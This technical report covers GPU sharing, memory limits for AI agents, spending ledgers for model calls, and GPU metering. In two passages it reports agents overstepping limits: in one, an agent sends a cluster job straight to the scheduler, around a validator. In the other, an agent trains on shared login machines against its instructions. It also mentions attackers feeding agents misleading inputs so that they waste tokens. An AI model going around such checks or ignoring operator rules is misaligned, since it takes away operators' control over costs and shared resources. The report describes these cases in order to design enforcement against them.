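Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one NVIDIA GPU into hardware partitions, up to seven on an H100. Each partition has its own memory and compute units, so a workload that needs more memory than its partition has gets an error, and one that needs more compute runs slower. Because the boundary is in the chip, changing the software inside a container doesn't move it. However, the partition sizes are fixed, and the carmaker NIO found it hard to match needs such as a sixth or an eighth of a GPU with MIG, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation case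 study *NIO improves GPU utilization for autonomous driving workloads with HAMi*.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on the same GPU at once. An administrator can cap the memory each process can allocate and the percentage of the GPU's compute units it can use. Both caps are optional, and they don't isolate processes as strongly as a MIG partition does, so a serious fault in one process can also terminate others that share the GPU.

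With time-slicing, workloads take turns on the GPU. NIO evaluated it and ruled it out for some production work because it lacks strict limits on memory and compute. A workload running alone can use the whole GPU, and each additional workload slows the rest. Every workload's data stays in GPU memory between turns, and when that memory is full, the next allocation fails, even if it comes from a workload that has used very little.

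Software limiters cap a workload's use of a shared GPU without partitioning the hardware. HAMi-core is a widely used limiter from HAMi, an open-source project for sharing GPUs and similar chips. It is a library that the container loads before the workload starts. The library intercepts calls to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for GPUs, and refuses any allocation that would exceed the workload's share. CNCF's *Does Kubernetes DRA replace HAMi* (2026) describes a check with two pods, each granted 8,000 mebibytes (a mebibyte, or MiB, is slightly more than a megabyte). When one pod tries to allocate more, it gets an out-of-memory error, even if the card has memory free, and the other pod keeps running. An operator can set memory shares in steps of one MiB and compute shares in steps of one percent.

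| Method | Memory cap | Compute cap | Enforcing layer | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | All of the card | All of the card | Kernel, by refusing access to other GPUs | Allocation fails; work runs at the card's full speed |
| MIG | Fixed sizes | Fixed sizes | GPU hardware | Allocation fails; work runs at the partition's speed |
| MPS | Optional | Optional percentage | NVIDIA's MPS software and driver | Allocation fails; work uses fewer compute units |
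| Time-slicing | None | None | None | Workloads compete until the card is full |
| HAMi-core | Steps of 1 MiB | Steps of 1 percent | Library in the workload's process | Allocation fails; further GPU work waits |
| dmem | Set in bytes | None | Kernel and GPU driver | Driver moves data off the GPU or refuses the allocation |

HAMi-core runs inside the process it is supposed to limit, so a workload that reaches the GPU without going through the library has no cap. CNCF's article, whose author contributes to HAMi, acknowledges this weakness and recommends MIG when tenants may be hostile. The library also has to recognise every way of allocating memory. According to Alauda's *Release Notes*, HAMi 2.6.1 fixed a miscount that occurred when programs used one of CUDA's asynchronous allocation calls. The miscount could have let an ordinary program exceed its share by accident. Each such gap needs its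 own fix, whereas a hardware partition doesn't depend on which call the program makes.

### A reserved share without a runtime limit

A scheduler can track GPU shares without enforcing them. NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler, released as open source in April 2025, assigns AI workloads to GPUs on Kubernetes and lets users request a fraction of a GPU or an amount of its memory. It made sure that the total requested never exceeded the card's capacity. According to HAMi's announcement of its work with the KAI team, nothing then held a workload to its share, so a container that had requested 2,000 MiB could see and use the whole card.

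Suppose two pods have each reserved 8,000 MiB on a card with 24,576 MiB. The scheduler correctly refuses a third pod that wants 12,000 MiB, since only 8,576 are unreserved. But if the first pod then takes 18,000 MiB, only 6,576 are left for the second. If the second pod tries to use more than that, it fails with an out-of-memory error, even if it is still within its 8,000 MiB share. The scheduler's records still show both pods within their limits.

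KAI's developers have since adopted HAMi-core. The HAMi team proposed the design in April 2025, and KAI's maintainers merged the two main changes on 28 May and 9 June 2026. The scheduler now passes each container its memory limit, and a separate component loads the library that enforces it. To enforce the limits, the operator has to switch on a setting in KAI and install that component; otherwise KAI works as before.

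In *HAMi-core and KAI Scheduler*, Song tested the combination on Google's Kubernetes service. Allocations within the share worked, and those beyond it failed. But he described the isolation as still maturing in summer 2026, with changes pending to how it enforces memory limits and supports containers that don't run as root. Song is affiliated with HAMi, so his test shows that the mechanism can work but is not an independent measurement of how often it does.

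The enforced limit can also differ slightly from the request. KAI converts a memory request into a fraction of the card with two decimal places. HAMi gives the example of a request for 4,096 MiB on a card with 15,360:

4,096 ÷ 15,360 = 0.2667, which KAI rounds to 0.27

0.27 × 15,360 ≈ 4,147 MiB

The workload gets 51 MiB more than requested, an error of 1.2 percent. On a card with 80 gigabytes, one hundredth is 800 megabytes, so the same rounding can shift a limit by several hundred megabytes. That difference matters little for a large model server but could be a large part of a small memory allocation.

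The integration limits only memory. HAMi lists compute limits under KAI as future work, although HAMi-core can apply them in HAMi's own platform. Kubex, a company that sells software for adjusting GPU shares, notes that workloads with memory limits can still slow each other down. Administrators can exempt a single pod or a whole namespace from HAMi-core, which is useful for trusted system software. An admission policy should reserve this exemption for administrators, because tenants who can set it can opt out of the limit.

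Kubernetes' own support for GPU shares has the same division between accounting and enforcement. Under Dynamic Resource Allocation, a feature called consumable capacity lets a pod request part of a device's memory, and the scheduler ensures that the total allocated doesn't exceed what the device has. CNCF calls it a "promise tracker" because it doesn't stop a container from taking more at runtime. HAMi now offers a driver that uses this feature for accounting and HAMi-core for enforcement. Its documentation forbids running the driver in the same cluster as HAMi's older mode. Each would keep its own record of the same GPU memory, so together they could allocate more than exists.

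Song recommends that operators test enforcement by having a workload request more memory than its share and confirming that the allocation fails. He argues that checking the memory figure a container displays is not enough, because the figure can be right even when nothing prevents the container from using more.

### When a fixed limit doesn't fit

Choosing a limit can be as hard as enforcing it, especially for AI agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and memory use every second during 144 runs of software engineering tasks. All the runs used the agent framework Claude Code, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Each run had its own container with no resource limits.

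The framework used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory, and almost all the variation came from the tools the agent ran. Reading a file needed very little, but running a test suite or installing packages could raise memory to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, usually for only one or two seconds. Peaks across all the tasks ranged from 197 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes. In the most extreme task, on a library for medical images, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264.

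The agents used on average 13 percent of one processor core with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory for each agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes has room for 32 to 64 of them. Memory therefore limits the number of agents, and most of the machine's processing power stays idle.

For the task on medical images, a reservation of 4,060 megabytes would leave more than 90 percent of the memory unused on average. With a hard limit near the average, the kernel would kill a process at the first large test run. If the kill ends the agent, its conversation and intermediate results are lost. Restarting is also slow, because starting the container and the framework took 31 to 48 percent of total task time. After a restart, the agent may choose a different approach with different memory needs. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took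 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

Past measurements are therefore a poor guide to the right limit. Memory needs can also grow within a run, so a limit that is adequate at first may later be too low. Most runs included loops in which the agent repeated the same test command at least three times, and in the worst case 502 megabytes remained in use afterwards.

In Linux, the memory limits of several groups of processes may add up to more than the machine has, because a limit does not reserve memory. The choice that Zheng and colleagues describe, between wasting memory and killing useful work, holds only if a limit is also a reservation. An operator could give each of 60 agents a limit of 4 gigabytes on a 128-gigabyte machine, expecting that few of them will peak together. This wastes much less memory than reserving 4 gigabytes for each agent. But if many do peak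 together, the machine runs out of memory although every agent is within its limit, and the kernel may kill an agent that was using little. A shared machine needs some way to slow the less important work before memory runs out.

Existing programs that watch for memory pressure and intervene run outside the kernel and take tens of milliseconds to react, which Zheng and colleagues consider too slow. But a monitor can sometimes act before a burst of one or two seconds ends. Memory sometimes grew by about 3 gigabytes in a second, and at that rate a delay of 50 milliseconds allows another 150 megabytes. A monitor can work if the operator leaves that much headroom.

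AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues' proposed system, moves the response to excess use into the kernel and sets limits for individual tool calls. A wrapper around the command shell runs each of the agent's commands in a temporary cgroup inside the agent's own. Small programs in the kernel slow a group that exceeds its limit or takes memory from a more important one. If slowing it isn't enough, they freeze it, which preserves the agent's work. Before running a command, the agent can say whether it expects to need much or little memory, and the wrapper adjusts that command's limit. If a command fails for lack of memory, the wrapper reports the peak usage to the agent and suggests a smaller attempt, such as running fewer tests.

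The kernel can slow or freeze processes and enforce the limit on the agent's whole group without the agent's cooperation. A command started without the wrapper has no limit of its own, but it stays in the agent's group because the kernel puts child processes there. The forecasts and the response to error messages depend on the agent. An agent that always claims to need a lot of memory gets looser limits on its commands, but it still can't exceed its group's limit. An operator who doesn't trust an agent can ignore its forecasts without weakening protection, though at some loss of efficiency.

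The evidence for AgentCgroup so far comes from a prototype. Zheng and colleagues tested it by replaying three recordings of memory use at 50 times the original speed, rather than running live agents. One recording had high priority and two had low. At their peaks, the three together needed 1,233 megabytes. With 1,100 megabytes available and no special controls, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8 percent longer.

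In a second test with 1,300 megabytes, the high-priority process's P95 allocation latency, the time within which 95 percent of its memory requests completed, fell 29 percent, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. This measures only access to memory under contention, so the agent's whole task would not necessarily finish 29 percent sooner. In a separate test of precision, the kernel delayed a process for within 2.3 percent of the intended two seconds. None of these tests covered the agent's forecasts or its reaction to error messages, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work. The kernel hooks for memory were still under review, so an operator needs a modified kernel to use them.

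## Spending limits for AI agents that call models and start other agents

A cluster's GPU quota doesn't limit what an AI agent spends on outside services, so an agent can run up a large bill while using very little of the cluster. The agent's own program is small, and the language model it calls usually runs on the hardware of a provider that charges for each API request. If the agent has cloud credentials, it can also rent machines outside the cluster. It can also start sub-agents, which work on parts of its task and make paid requests of their own.

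An agent's model calls can cost far more than its GPU time. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes agents that turned 1,000 research papers into runnable experiments. The median paper took 0.4 GPU-hours and 28 million input tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $1 per million input tokens, the GPU time would cost $1.20 and the tokens $28. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, gives agents a GPU-hour budget for their experiments. In the one task that itself calls a language model, each run has a separate spending limit for those calls.

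Limiting the number of steps an agent takes doesn't reliably limit its spending, because one step can cost far more than another. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reviewed eight widely used agent frameworks. All eight could cap an agent's iterations and running time, but none had the kind of cost budget the paper proposes.

### Runaway bills

Ye and Tan repeat an account from late 2025 in which two of a team's four agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The system had no stop condition, no budget and no live record of its costs. The account is secondhand, so it is an illustration rather than a documented case.

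The best-documented cases are smaller. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and April 2026, each with a quotation from a public bug report. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the agent kept condensing its own conversation in a loop. The largest loss Khan highlights, about $2,150, also fell on a single user.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan started with popular GitHub projects and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost. He then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This method selects for failures and leaves out closed products and the many users who never had a problem. Khan acknowledges this and claims only that the failure recurs across independent projects.

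The figure of 63 is also uncertain. It comes from a set of 110 entries that includes feature requests and maintainers' admissions that a budget control didn't exist. A second reader agreed closely with Khan's labels overall, but distinguishing unfixed bugs from feature requests was hardest. The published data use different labels, so readers can't recover the 63 by filtering the data.

As a check, Khan examined 20 projects chosen by popularity, without using cost-related keywords, and found at least one qualifying report in 12 of them. Only one person classified these reports, and the result does not show what share of agents overspend.

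Khan also sorted the 110 entries by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries, and 11 involved work an agent had delegated to others. Two readers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the counts are rough. They still suggest that an operator should expect ordinary faults, such as a program repeating a failed call, at least as much as an agent trying to evade its limit.

### Reserving the most a call could cost

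A simple budget check adds up what the agent has spent and stops it once the total reaches the limit, so the last call can push spending over the limit. If an agent has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget and its next call costs 50 cents, the total reaches $10.40 before the check stops the agent.

Reservation and settlement prevents this by committing the money first. It needs a ledger, the record of what the agent has spent and what it has reserved, and it handles each call in five steps:

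1. Estimate the most the call could cost.
2. Reserve that amount in the ledger, or refuse the call if it doesn't fit. This step must be atomic, meaning that no other reservation can come between the check and the update.
3. Dispatch the request, with a limit on the length of the output.
4. Settle the call by recording what it cost.
5. Release the rest of the reservation.

For a call to a language model, the maximum is

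maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

Suppose an agent sends 40,000 tokens at $3 per million and allows an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at $15 per million. The call can cost at most $0.12 + $0.12 = $0.24, and the ledger reserves that amount. If the answer is only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.12 + $0.015 = $0.135, and the ledger releases the remaining $0.105.

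If no call costs more than its reservation, and the ledger keeps past costs plus open reservations within the budget, total spending can't exceed the budget. Khan points out that a cluster quota is easier to enforce, because the number of GPUs a job will occupy is known when the job is admitted. The price of a model call depends on an answer the model hasn't written yet, so the ledger has to reserve an upper estimate.

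Khan compared reservation with five existing controls on an agent that had a two-cent budget and was stuck in a retry loop. Three of the controls limited the number of steps, and two checked the cost after each call. The agent exceeded its budget in all 30 runs under each of the five controls, and in none under reservation. In a related test with other models, a step limit let spending reach roughly 14 times the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the models' random variation, so they count as one demonstration rather than 30 independent trials. Reservation also prevented overruns in a separate test of 160 runs that varied more.

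The method works with simple software. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as Khan's library, provided it used the same estimates.

### When a call's outcome is unknown

A call can fail in a way that leaves its cost unknown. The connection may drop after the provider has received the request, or the agent's machine may crash before the answer arrives. The provider may have done the work and charged for it, or it may never have started.

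Releasing a reservation when a call times out is unsafe because the provider may still charge for it. If the ledger releases the $2 reserved for a call and the agent tries again, the two attempts may cost $4 while the ledger shows only $2. A retry loop can repeat this error many times.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the reservation open until it has established what happened to the request. The system writes the reservation to permanent storage before sending the request, so the reservation survives a crash. It doesn't resend the request while the outcome is unknown, and it may hold back later calls until the outcome is established.

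*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) releases a reservation only when the system can certify that the call never started. A missing response does not count as proof of this. If the call may have started and no better measurement is available, the ledger charges the full reserved amount. If the provider offers a receipt that can be looked up later, the system can use it to determine whether the call started.

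Both rules make the ledger more likely to overstate spending than to understate it. An agent on an unreliable connection may therefore use up its recorded budget before it has spent all the money. An operator can correct an overcount later from the provider's bill, but by then an undercount would already have let the agent overspend.

Many providers send an answer piece by piece and report the token count at the end, so if the agent cancels partway through, the count may never arrive. Khan recommends treating any figure from a cancelled answer as provisional until the operator has compared it with the bill.

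### Two sub-agents and the last two dollars

Suppose an agent with a $10 budget has spent $8 and starts two sub-agents. Each sub-agent reads the ledger, finds $2 remaining and makes a call that costs $2. Both calls were within the balance that the sub-agents had read, but the total is now

8 + 2 + 2 = 12 dollars

This is the same race condition that Kubernetes must prevent when two users request the last GPU. It is easier to trigger here because a model call can take seconds or minutes, and a simple program records the cost only when the answer comes back. Any sub-agent that checks the balance in the meantime gets an outdated figure.

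With atomic reservation, the first sub-agent reserves $2, which brings spending plus reservations to $10 and leaves nothing available for the second. The ledger rejects the second sub-agent's request before it reaches the provider. If the first call costs only $1.50, the ledger releases the remaining 50 cents, and the second sub-agent can try a smaller call.

Khan tested the race condition with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 0.06 cents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so all three together cost 0.069 cents. When the sub-agents checked the balance without reserving anything, they exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three other methods kept them within the budget in every run. The first was a Python counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve part of it. The second was the same design in Rust. The third divided the budget among the sub-agents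 before they started.

Some of these three results are more informative than others. The Rust counter ran with a shorter prompt, at about 0.001 cents per call, so its three calls couldn't have exceeded the budget even without the counter. The relevant evidence is that it admitted only one call at a time, as the Python counter did. The divided budget gave each sub-agent 0.02 cents, less than the 0.031 cents each call had to reserve, so no sub-agent did any work. When Khan raised the total to 0.1 cents, all three ran and stayed within that total.

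The locked Python counter also admitted only one call, although the budget had room for two. Each call reserved 0.031 cents, so holding two reservations at once would have taken 0.062 cents, just over the budget. But the first call ended up costing 0.023 cents, leaving 0.037, enough to reserve a second. A program that waits and retries after a refusal can therefore complete more calls within the same budget than one that gives up.

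Dividing the budget in advance avoids the shared balance. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for running agents. When a parent agent delegates work, the software subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. If the parent has a limit on tokens or money, the sub-agent must have one too. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus $5 would have raised a parent's budget from $10 to $15. The developers fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative.

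If a parent divides its budget among sub-agents, one may run out while another leaves most of its share unused. Zhang's system instead charges each action to the sub-agent, its parent and every agent above them. Suppose a parent with $10 starts three sub-agents with limits of $5 each. None can exceed $5, and together they can't exceed $10, although their limits add up to $15. The parent's budget needs atomic reservation here because the sub-agents still compete for it.

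Khan's Rust library addresses a different weakness, that a developer might forget the lock. It represents a budget as a value that a program can't copy or use again after handing it over. The compiler rejects any program that tries, so the developer finds the mistake before the agent runs. This protects against errors in code that uses the library, but it doesn't restrict a program that calls the provider without it.

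### Estimates that are too high or too low

A cautious estimate ties up money the agent won't spend. Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the length of the request, adds a safety margin and assumes the answer will use its full allowance. It typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. For a service with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each, it can reserve $3,000 for $500 of use. This matters most to customers who must pay in advance.

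Reserving more than a task costs also makes the ledger refuse work that the budget could cover. Khan added the method to Rig, a framework for building agents, and gave one agent 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the ledger refused the other 18. The completed tasks cost about 0.18 cents each on average, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. But the ledger reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or roughly one cent per task, which exceeded the remaining budget.

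Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation to within about 10 percent of the actual cost. In Khan's tests, the request added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The delay may matter less for a research agent that works for hours than for a customer service agent.

An estimate that is too low is worse, because spending can then exceed the budget. The main cause is hidden reasoning, the long intermediate notes that some models write and the user pays for but never receives. According to Khan, these notes can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the output limit he relies on doesn't cover them. In the earlier example, 40,000 hidden tokens at $15 per million would add 60 cents to a call when the ledger had reserved only 24 cents for it.

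Providers offer separate settings that limit reasoning tokens, and Khan recommends these as the main control for reasoning models. The ledger can then add the maximum cost of those tokens to each reservation. At the same price, a limit of 1,024 tokens adds about 1.5 cents per call. The settings differ between providers, so operators have to check which tokens the limit covers for each model.

The ledger also depends on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of them went over budget. When the provider reported only one fifth, every session went over budget, by an average of 138 percent. Correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23 percent. The simulation assumes that the bill is available that quickly, but real billing data often arrive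 later. An operator who doubts the reports can decline to release any part of a reservation. This keeps spending within budget if the estimates are high enough, but each call then uses up its full reserved amount.

### Where the ledger sits

Even a correct ledger needs complete mediation, which depends on where the ledger runs and on what else the agent can reach.

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts sets limits on tokens, calls, time and money for each task, and defines conditions for success and for stopping. The agent can check a monitor to see how much it has used. In Khan's comparison, Agent Contracts refused calls that would exceed the budget in advance as reliably as Khan's own system. But Agent Contracts runs in the application's software, and the developer has to invoke the check before every model call. If part of the program omits the check, or the agent can run code with access to the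 provider's key, some spending will not be counted.

Zhang's Agent libOS keeps the ledger of resource use in a runtime outside the agent's control. The agent can write new tools for itself, but those tools can act only by sending requests to the runtime, which checks budget and permission separately. Zhang doesn't claim the isolation of an operating-system kernel, and the guarantee doesn't cover actions that reach the machine directly. The ledger tracks calls, tokens, bytes and processor time rather than money. It counts a model request and its retries as one call, so its totals won't match a provider's invoice.

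Chen and colleagues designed Bounded Autonomy for cases where an attacker feeds an agent misleading documents or error messages to make it waste tokens. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway that the operator controls, and the platform holds the provider's keys, so an agent tricked into making endless calls cannot reach the model directly.

The ledger in Bounded Autonomy divides a fixed total into five parts: tokens already spent, tokens reserved for calls in progress, unspent grants to subtasks, a general pool and a recovery pool. For example, the total might be 1,000,000 tokens, with 100,000 in the recovery pool and 200,000 granted to one subtask. If a call reserves 30,000 tokens from that grant and uses 12,000, the ledger records 12,000 as spent and returns the other 18,000 to the subtask's grant. The five parts still add up to 1,000,000, and any other sum would reveal a bookkeeping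 error.

Each subtask gets its ordinary grant only once. Restarting it, renaming it or giving it to another agent doesn't produce a new grant, so a retry loop can't keep refilling its own budget. The guarantee assumes that the gateway is intact and that no call uses more than its reservation. If one does, the system stops the run and records a fault, but the tokens have already been used. The ledger counts only model tokens. Tool calls have limits on number, duration and output size, but a tool that rents cloud machines would also need a budget in money.

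Nexus, the component that checks compute requests in Lu and colleagues' project, counts GPU-hours. The agent works in a container and can't start jobs on the cluster. To request one, it writes a short file giving the number of GPUs, and another component turns the file into a job request. Nexus forwards the request to the cluster only if it fits within the remaining budget and the cap on simultaneous use. The budget could be as high as 70 GPU-hours per paper. If a machine failure interrupts a job, the cluster runs it again from the beginning and doesn't count the incomplete attempt against the budget, so the hardware may run for longer than the budget shows.

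| System | Main units | Where the ledger sits | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts | Tokens, calls, time, money | In the application that runs the agent | It can read its usage; a call that skips the check goes uncounted |
| Zhang's Agent libOS | Calls, tokens, bytes, processor time | In a runtime outside the agent | Only the runtime's own interface, if the runtime contains the agent |
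| Chen and colleagues' Bounded Autonomy | Model tokens | In the operator's service, behind a gateway | Only the gateway; the platform holds the keys |
| Lu and colleagues' Nexus | GPU-hours | In a service outside the agent's container | It can request jobs and learn its remaining budget |

An agent can sometimes bypass a check that runs outside it. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a research assistant for computing clusters with a validator that checks resource requests. The agent also had an ordinary command line under the researcher's account, and in the case the paper records, it submitted its job straight to the scheduler. The validator's limits therefore applied only to requests that the agent chose to send through it. To close this gap, an operator has to remove the direct route or enforce the same limit in the scheduler. For model calls, this means keeping the provider's keys in the gateway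 and blocking other network connections to paid services.

Model providers and cloud companies can also limit spending on the whole account, and the agent's software can't bypass that limit. Khan considers such limits stronger, within their scope, than anything on the customer's side. But they can't divide a budget among the sub-agents of one session or add up spending across several providers. He recommends using both provider and customer limits, with the provider's as a backstop in case the customer's own ledger fails.

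### Telling the agent its budget

An operator can also tell the agent its budget, so that it can choose a method that uses less of it or finish early. Without this information, an agent may use nearly all of its budget on exploration and then have a request refused before it has produced anything. Lu and colleagues show their agents the remaining GPU budget after each job. When the budget runs out, the system tells the agent to wrap up with the results it has.

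Ye and Tan review research that supports this. In work on a method called TALE, giving models a token budget cut their token use by 68 percent and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Another project found that allowing agents more tool calls didn't improve their results by itself, but making them aware of the budget did. However, the TALE researchers also found that models often exceeded tight budgets, which is when operators most need models to stay within the limit.

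Agents are also poor at predicting how much they will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to predict, at each step of a task, the least and the most they would still use, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Models that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at predicting their use, with a correlation of about 0.35. Training improved the predictions, but even then actual use fell within the predicted range at most 47 percent of the time. These forecasts may help an operator decide which runs to examine, but they are too unreliable to replace a limit.

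An agent can also break a plain instruction. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran experiments on a shared cluster. Its instructions prohibited training on the login machines, which all users share. After the agent trained there once, the researchers stopped relying on the instruction alone and added a script that rejected training commands outside a scheduled job. One violation is little evidence of how often agents disobey, and it doesn't show why this one did.

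Enforcing a limit by refusing a call halfway through a task can waste all the compute the agent has used so far, and an agent can do no work at all if its budget is smaller than the reservation for one call. Chen and colleagues note that unlimited retries let an attacker keep wasting tokens, but stopping at the first failure throws away valid progress. Their recovery pool is a compromise that lets an interrupted subtask resume from its last verified state, with a fixed number of attempts and a supply of tokens that cannot be refilled.

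The two approaches work well together because the enforced limit doesn't depend on the budget the agent is told. With a $10 budget, an operator can tell the agent that it has $9 and reserve the last dollar for saving its files and writing a summary. If the agent plans well, it finishes within the $9. If it tries to spend more, the ledger blocks ordinary calls at $9 and allows only those closing steps, up to $10.

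## Measuring actual use and stopping an overrun

An operator can reserve the cost of a model call in advance because the call is short and has a maximum price. A training job may hold its GPUs for days, and its arithmetic and electricity use depend on how it runs. The kernel enforces a memory limit by refusing the excess, but to enforce a limit on a running job's total FLOP or energy, the operator needs a meter. How closely the operator can enforce that limit depends on how accurate the meter is and how quickly the operator can stop the job.

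### From a counter on the chip to an alert

Counters on an NVIDIA GPU record events such as the clock cycles in which a processing unit was busy. The driver, the system software that controls the GPU, makes these counts available to a collector on the same machine, such as NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take one every 100 milliseconds.

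An exporter then publishes the readings with labels that show where they came from. A sample record in *Monitoring GPUs in Kubernetes with DCGM* gives a GPU's power draw as 24.5 watts, along with the machine, namespace, pod and container. Exporters can look up which pod holds which GPU through the Pod Resources API, which Kubernetes (2020) describes as a companion to such tools. A central database collects the labelled readings, often every 30 seconds. If the running total exceeds the limit, a rule alerts someone or starts an automatic response.

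On a Slurm cluster, the operator has to match each reading with the job that held the GPU at the time. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, describe a tool that did this on a university cluster with 319 GPUs. It read the counters every 100 milliseconds, saved them once a minute and fetched job records from Slurm about once an hour, using less than 1 percent of one processor core. That schedule suited a study of past use, but if an operator used the tool to enforce a limit, a job could run for up to an hour before the tool matched the readings to it.

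### What the readings mean

| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated GPU-hours | GPUs granted, multiplied by the time held | Whether the GPUs did any work |
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any program was running on the GPU | How much of the GPU the program used |
| SM activity | Share of the GPU's processing blocks with work assigned, averaged over time | Whether the work was calculating or waiting for data |
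| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix units were active | The number format, and work on other units |
| Memory used | GPU memory that the workload occupies | Whether the workload is doing anything with it |
| Power | Watts that the whole board draws | Which workload draws them |

The figure most people see is GPU utilisation, which NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi displays. It can read 100 percent while the GPU does very little. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do its calculations. Sheinberg and colleagues ran an endless loop on different numbers of SMs and found that utilisation could still read 100 percent when the job occupied a single SM, less than 1 percent of the chip.

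SM activity corrects for this by averaging over all the SMs, but it counts an SM as active even if its work is waiting for data from memory. Tensor activity better reflects the arithmetic that matters for AI, because it covers the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. But NVIDIA notes that a reading of 20 percent could mean either that a fifth of the SMs are working at full capacity or that all of them are working at a fifth of their capacity.

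Low utilisation is normal on a shared cluster. Over ten days in autumn 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues measured overall compute utilisation of 29 percent, although requests for several GPUs waited a median of two days in the queue. Half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5 percent SM activity. Charging for allocated GPU-hours would therefore produce very different bills from charging for measured activity.

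Power draw is a poor substitute for counting operations. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which tests H100 and H200 GPUs, reports differences of up to 100 watts depending on whether a benchmark's arrays held constant or random numbers. Random data makes more transistors switch, so the GPU draws more power for the same calculation.

### Estimating FLOP from the counters

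Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate how much of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed a job achieves from two readings:

fraction of peak = tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The second factor accounts for the GPU slowing its clock to control heat and power. If an H100's tensor activity averages 50 percent and its clock averages 1,464 megahertz, which is 80 percent of the 1,830 maximum for its tensor cores, the GPU achieves 0.50 × 0.80 = 40 percent of its peak. With a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP per second each, 64 GPUs running at that level for 72 hours perform 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the total for the example job at the start of this report.

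The method needs no cooperation from the program, but the operator has to know the number format, because the same counter reading represents twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The counter also doesn't count work on the GPU's ordinary cores. This matters little for most AI training, where nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A job that avoided the tensor cores would show SM activity without tensor activity, and it would run far more slowly, because an H100's tensor cores do sixteen times as many 16-bit operations per cycle as its ordinary cores do in 32-bit.

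In tests on isolated matrix multiplications, the average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the GPU and number format. Much of it arose because the GPU pads matrices to fit fixed block sizes and the counter includes the arithmetic on the padding.

The estimate was less accurate on real jobs. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA compared it with figures that the training software calculated from each model's design for 608 jobs. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Because the jobs averaged only 25 percent of peak, the typical gap was about a quarter of the figure being estimated. For about one job in five, the gap was over 10 points.

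Some of these differences came from errors in the training software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 percent of peak, while the counters indicated 26 percent. The software had assumed that part of the model worked on larger matrices than it did. The corrected figure was 18 percent, so the counters were closer but still too high. The correlation between the two methods was 0.53 across all 608 jobs and 0.78 without the 82 affected by such errors.

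The errors largely cancelled across all the jobs, with averages of 25.0 and 25.1 percent. An operator can therefore use the estimate to track a cluster's total or to pick out jobs for review, but it would be hard to justify killing a single job because its estimated FLOP had just crossed a limit.

### Gaps in the power readings

Some operators meter energy instead, because it determines part of the bill. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked some of them against an external power meter. On the A100, each reading covered only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. The H100's "instant" reading had the same gap, while its default reading was a one-second average.

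The gap matters most when a workload alternates between heavy and light phases at about the same pace as the readings, because the readings may then fall mainly in one phase. With a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the standard deviation of the error reached 30 percent. Yang and colleagues brought it below 5 percent by inserting short delays, so that the readings fell on different parts of the cycle. However, an operator can't ask every customer to add delays to a program.

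Even under a steady load, power readings were off by up to about 5 percent in most cases. NVIDIA claimed an error of 5 watts in its documentation, but 5 percent of a 700-watt GPU is 35 watts. Driver updates also changed the default reading on some GPUs from a one-second average to a 100-millisecond average and back again.

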